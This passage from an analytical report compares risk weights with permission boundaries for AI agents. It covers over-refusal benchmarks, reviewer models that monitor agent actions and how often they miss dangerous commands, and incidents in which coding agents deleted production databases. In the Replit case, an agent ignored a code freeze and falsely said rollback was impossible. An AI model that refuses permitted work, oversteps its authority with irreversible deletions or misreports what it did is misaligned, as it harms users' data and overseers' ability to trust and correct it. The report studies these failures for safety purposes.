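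In a test of harmful replies, the average safety score over the worst fifth of outcomes was −2.83 for the original model, 0.98 with the risk level stated in the prompt, and 8.54 with training. A model trained only for that level scored 8.58. Training can therefore produce a control that works at settings the model wasn't trained on. The main experiments used Pythia-70M without tools. That model is tiny by current standards, and a large model might follow a written risk level much better.

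This test also involved little trade-off, so an operator could have always chosen the most cautious model with almost no loss. A model trained only for the worst tenth of outcomes scored 9.14 over the worst 80%, compared with 9.21 for a model trained for the worst 80%. Another model scored the harm in these tests, although a second AI judge also strongly preferred the trained model's replies to those from prompting alone.

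### When refusal looks like safety

An agent can lower its harm score simply by doing less, as *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The method aims to maximise an action's contribution to the task minus its side effects, with no adjustable weight. The model first lists three to five safety constraints. It generates several candidate actions, combines the good ones and alters the poor ones, and GPT-4o selects among the results. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the agent stops.

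Wan and colleagues compared LCO with two earlier safety methods, Self Defense and Goal Priority, on the simulated tools of ToolEmu. The results with GPT-4 as the agent were:

| Method | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 22.2% | 7.57 |
| Self Defense | 7.0% | 4.17 |
| Goal Priority | 16.2% | 7.58 |
| LCO | 7.0% | 7.28 |

LCO and Self Defense had the same rate of unsafe behaviour, but Self Defense reduced the agent's helpfulness by nearly half. These figures depend on AI judges. The paper also reports a rate of unsafe behaviour for LCO with GPT-3.5 of 7.0% in the main results but 2.1% in a later comparison.

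Even a separate measure of usefulness may not show why an agent failed. Pan and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 36.7% for their system with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack. They define it as the share of harmless cases that a defence flags as risky. But for every method in their comparison, the rate equals 100% minus the share of tasks completed. Even an agent with no defence, which cannot flag any cases, has a rate of 43.3%. The rate therefore seems to include both unnecessary refusals and ordinary mistakes.

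*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to distinguish these causes. The researchers took harmful agent tasks and wrote four versions of each with the same tools and similar steps. One was ordinary permitted work, one looked risky but was permitted, one looked routine but was forbidden, and one was openly harmful. They scored task completion and unsafe actions separately. To exclude failures through lack of skill, they counted a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary action while it still had a safe way to finish.

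Yang and colleagues tested 17 configurations of models and agent software on 1,000 such sets of tasks. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
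| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were equally safe on the forbidden tasks, but Kimi completed about twice as many of the matching permitted ones, so GPT-5.5's additional failures did not make it measurably safer. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that many of the failures were due more to refusal than to lack of skill. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so the model was able to do most of them, but it was much less safe on the forbidden ones. SmolLM3-3B did badly on both measures, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the tasks.

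The agent's software also affects the results. With the agent program OpenClaw, which encourages the model to keep using tools until it finishes, GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and remained 99.5% safe on the forbidden ones.

None of these agents had an explicit λ, so the results do not measure the effect of raising a risk penalty. They do show that a penalty based on appearances would block some permitted actions. A permitted deletion may look as dangerous as a forbidden one, so a stronger penalty on deletion would block both.

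### A weight or a boundary

Supporters of an adjustable weight point out that operators have different needs. Iyer and Babu suggest that a personal assistant could use a smaller λ than an agent that handles a company's finances. A weighted penalty also varies with the severity of the harm, while a rule that forbids a whole class of actions may block useful work to prevent a trivial loss. A fixed rule still gives up benefit to reduce risk, as in Li and colleagues' ranking test.

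The argument for a boundary is that permission is separate from the amount of harm. If a user hasn't authorised a payment, a larger benefit doesn't make it acceptable, but a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk penalty with any finite λ. A boundary is also easier to check than a score. Iyer and Babu's gate stopped the planted instructions at every λ, as long as nobody could forge an authorisation.

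Yang and colleagues are closer to the boundary view. They use over-refusal to diagnose why an agent failed, not as a second quantity to trade against task success. But their formal objective is to complete as many permitted tasks as possible while keeping the rate of unsafe actions at or below a limit ε. Unless ε is zero, this objective accepts some unsafe actions in return for more completed work, and such a limit is closely related mathematically to a weight.

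They improved both measures on average by training a 14-billion-parameter model to revise the agent's written reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned during the task. Across ten configurations, completion of risky-looking permitted tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks rose by 5.4. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8% with no loss of safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks, but its safety score across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

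By contrast, GuardAgent, an earlier system that writes code to block unsafe tool calls, raised GPT-5.5's safety on the forbidden tasks only from 99.5% to 99.9% and lowered its completion of the permitted tasks from 28.7% to 18.2%. An untrained version of the rewriting model had the opposite effect, raising completion to 46.7% and lowering safety to 87.6%. Both systems improved one measure but worsened the other, while the trained version improved one without worsening the other by using the evidence better.

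An agent can use a boundary to rule out unauthorised actions and a weight to choose among the rest. But the agent may not know which side of the boundary an action falls on. If an operator permits the deletion of stale records only, there is still a 5.3% chance after one "stale" report that the record is live and deleting it is forbidden. A gate that accepts one report as proof would allow the deletion anyway. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, reading a file establishes approval to delete it, but in a real system this would be weak evidence of approval.

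### Who assigns the risk scores

A precise λ helps little if the risk scores it multiplies are unreliable. A human researcher independently rated 150 of the tools in Li and colleagues' collection. These ratings matched the released ones for only 60.0% of the tools and were within one level for 77.3%. The larger disagreements were mainly over tools with unclear access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher rated as more dangerous. A system trained on the released ratings would therefore tend to penalise such tools too little.

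Yang and colleagues had AI judges rate each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety, and counted a score of at least 2 as a pass. Human scores were within one point of the automatic ones in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety. However, two scores within one point of each other could still differ on whether a run passed, because a 1 was a fail and a 2 was a pass.

Pan and colleagues tested their system with random errors in 10% of its risk scores. The average attack success rate rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel when the system averages over many samples, but a consistent error, such as a rule that flags "delete" as dangerous but misses a tool named "purge", would not.

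The studies also differ in how well they separated tuning from testing. Li and colleagues chose λ on requests that they excluded from the final results. Pan and colleagues used the same attack tests for tuning and testing. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks in their benchmark themselves, and their default of λ = 2 lies safely above the step in that same benchmark. None of these studies shows that the chosen λ will suit another company's tools.

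### Fixed scores and beliefs

None of the systems that penalise or limit risk in these studies keeps a belief in the sense of a probability distribution over hidden facts:

| System | What it records or estimates | What it penalises or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Babu | Facts that are either established or not | A fixed risk level for each tool |
| Li and colleagues | How relevant a tool is to the request | A predicted risk for each tool |
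| Pan and colleagues | Past outputs and the total cost so far | The worst costs among sampled outputs |
| Joshi and colleagues | Scores for each response | The average cost of each intervention |
| Wan and colleagues | The current state and written constraints | Side effects, as another model judges them |

Pan and colleagues' system comes closest because it uses a range of possible outcomes, but it draws them from the agent's own model and doesn't track the probability that a tool is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe their tasks as partly hidden from the agent, but the agents they tested didn't track explicit probabilities either.

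In the deletion scenario with λ = 1, deletion is worth −12 for a record with an 80% chance of being stale and 8.7 for one with two independent "stale" reports, so a belief-state planner would delete only the second. A system that gives the deletion tool a fixed risk of 4 applies the same penalty to both, and raising λ makes it less likely to delete either one. Another check on the first record would not change the penalty, so the system has no reason to run one. None of these experiments varied λ in an agent whose estimate of harm depended on a probability like the record's chance of being stale.

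## Evidence from agents in use

Public evidence about agents working on real systems comes from developers' studies of their own products, accounts by people whose data an agent deleted, and descriptions of how products allow or block actions. It suggests that few agent actions are irreversible, that people approve nearly all permission requests, and that products limit risk mainly through rules.

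### Irreversible actions, questions and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on the company's Claude models, and on sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Claude classified both, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data.

Claude classified 0.8% of the sampled tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. In the researchers' tests, Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a single call, which may not show whether a backup exists.

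A low rate per call can add up over a task. If each of 100 calls had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real figure could be much lower if a few agents make most of the irreversible calls. Anthropic couldn't measure the real figure in this study because it couldn't group customers' calls into tasks. It also couldn't reliably separate real actions from tests. The 0.8% includes correct actions as well as mistakes, so it doesn't measure expected harm.

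In Claude Code, new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

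Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, it stopped to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval for an action in 11%. Anthropic sees some calibration in this pattern but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also take more steps, so a fixed chance of asking at each step could produce part of the same pattern. Unlike the laboratory tests, these logs don't show which questions were worth asking.

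### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on code changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The test version and the live app shared one database, which he had not expected.

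The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

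Lemkin could verify the deletion and the false claim about the rollback. The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible reply to an accusation even if the reply doesn't describe what led to the action. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, "when pushed", wrote that it had panicked. SaaStr adds that the agent had just seen empty query results.

If the queries did return nothing, the table might have been empty, the queries might have been wrong, or the connection might have failed. An agent that assigned a probability to each possibility could have run a harmless check before deleting anything. But the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the state of the database or judged it correctly and failed to follow the freeze.

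### A state file for the wrong system

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a case from 26 February 2026 in which the agent's mistake about the state is easier to trace. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. His new computer didn't have this file, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

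Meanwhile, he copied the old state file from his previous computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the old file over the current one. It then wrote that removing the resources with Terraform's destroy command would be "cleaner and simpler". But the old file described the live platform for his courses, so the command deleted the platform's database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of student work. The cloud provider found another copy and restored it a day later.

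The agent gave this reason before the deletion, so it wasn't an after-the-fact excuse, though it may be incomplete. The plan made sense while the state file listed only the duplicates. Unpacking the old file changed what the same command would do, and the agent did not account for this change, as the prediction step in a belief update would. A list of the resources due for removal would have revealed the error.

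Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. It had advised him to keep his two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Incident reports like these can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because they don't include the number of similar tasks that went well. They can also contain basic factual errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the database.

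Companies see more cases than the public does, but they choose which ones to publish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes examples from an internal incident log without giving a total. In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

### Permission prompts and automated reviewers

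Many coding agents ask the user before they run a risky command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe, so the company also tested whether people notice dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

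A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose a person approves 97% of safe deletions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. In the deletion scenario, approval after one "stale" report would raise the odds that the record is stale from 18:1 to only about 20:1. A second independent "stale" report instead of the approval would raise them to 81:1. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with data they would miss.

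In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026, and had a model grade the severity of any harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so the two groups may also have differed in their users and tasks.

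*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer's two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the model then reasons in writing about anything the filter flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

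The product has no explicit λ, but these error rates imply a trade-off. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. The second stage is therefore worth having only if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times the harm of a needless block. A block often just makes the agent try another route. The second stage may still be a sensible choice, but an operator would need to know how serious the missed actions were to judge it.

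### Recovery and handover

A product can also reduce the harm of a mistake by making it easier to undo. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, reports that the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, and that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway has since recovered all the data and now allows 48 hours to undo deletions made this way.

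Suppose a similar recovery period reduced the harm of deleting a live record from 100 to 2. With a benefit of 10, one "stale" report would then justify deletion at any λ below 90, instead of only below 1.8. The harm would fall this much only if someone noticed the mistake in time. Replit took a different approach after Lemkin's case and separated test data from live data. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can't delete live data through this copy, but it could still read an outdated value if the copy lags.

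Other products pass difficult tasks to a person. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam relays a September 2026 Reuters report on Meta's test of human callers for its Muse agent. Muse calls businesses to book appointments or ask for prices, and in the test it could hand a call it couldn't complete to a trained contractor. Meta gave the feature to half of its employees. A vice-president reported that human callers succeeded in 95–98% of tests, more often than the agent alone.

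Some employees worried that contractors would receive private information. Meta said feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that it would use the test to add privacy protections before a public release. A planner with a risk penalty would weigh the harm of a possible leak from handing over the call against the better chance of success. According to Shivam, Muse hands over calls it can't complete, so it wouldn't hand over a call in which it confidently booked the wrong appointment.

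Google's Duplex, an earlier calling system, also used human help of this kind. In 2019, a person started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so people took part in about 36% of all calls.

### Rules in place of a risk weight

A limited search of product documentation and engineering posts found no deployed agent that keeps an explicit belief state or lets operators set a risk weight. Such agents may exist, since companies don't publish everything about how their products work.

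The closest example was in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a description of a code change, says that an early automated reviewer approved an action only if its risk score was below 80. This is a limit on estimated risk rather than a risk penalty. In *RADAR at Meta*, Vaughan (2026) says the Codex reviewer only approves or rejects, and contrasts it with RADAR, Meta's system for reviewing code changes, which uses risk tiers and confidence thresholds.

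OpenAI says the current Codex reviewer considers an action's likely impact, the user's intent and the security policy. It can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Companies can make it more or less cautious by rewording its policy. Claude Code's reviewer also has rules that companies can edit, and it never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, whatever the benefit.

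In the deletion scenario, a belief-state planner with λ = 5 deletes a record only when the odds that it is stale exceed 50 to 1, so it would delete after two independent "stale" reports but not after one. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, can't tell whether the status tool returned "stale" or "live". As Anthropic first described it, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' replies, so that instructions planted in the replies can't influence it. Anthropic later gave the reviewer some direct information about the state by showing it which unsaved code changes a command would discard before the command runs.
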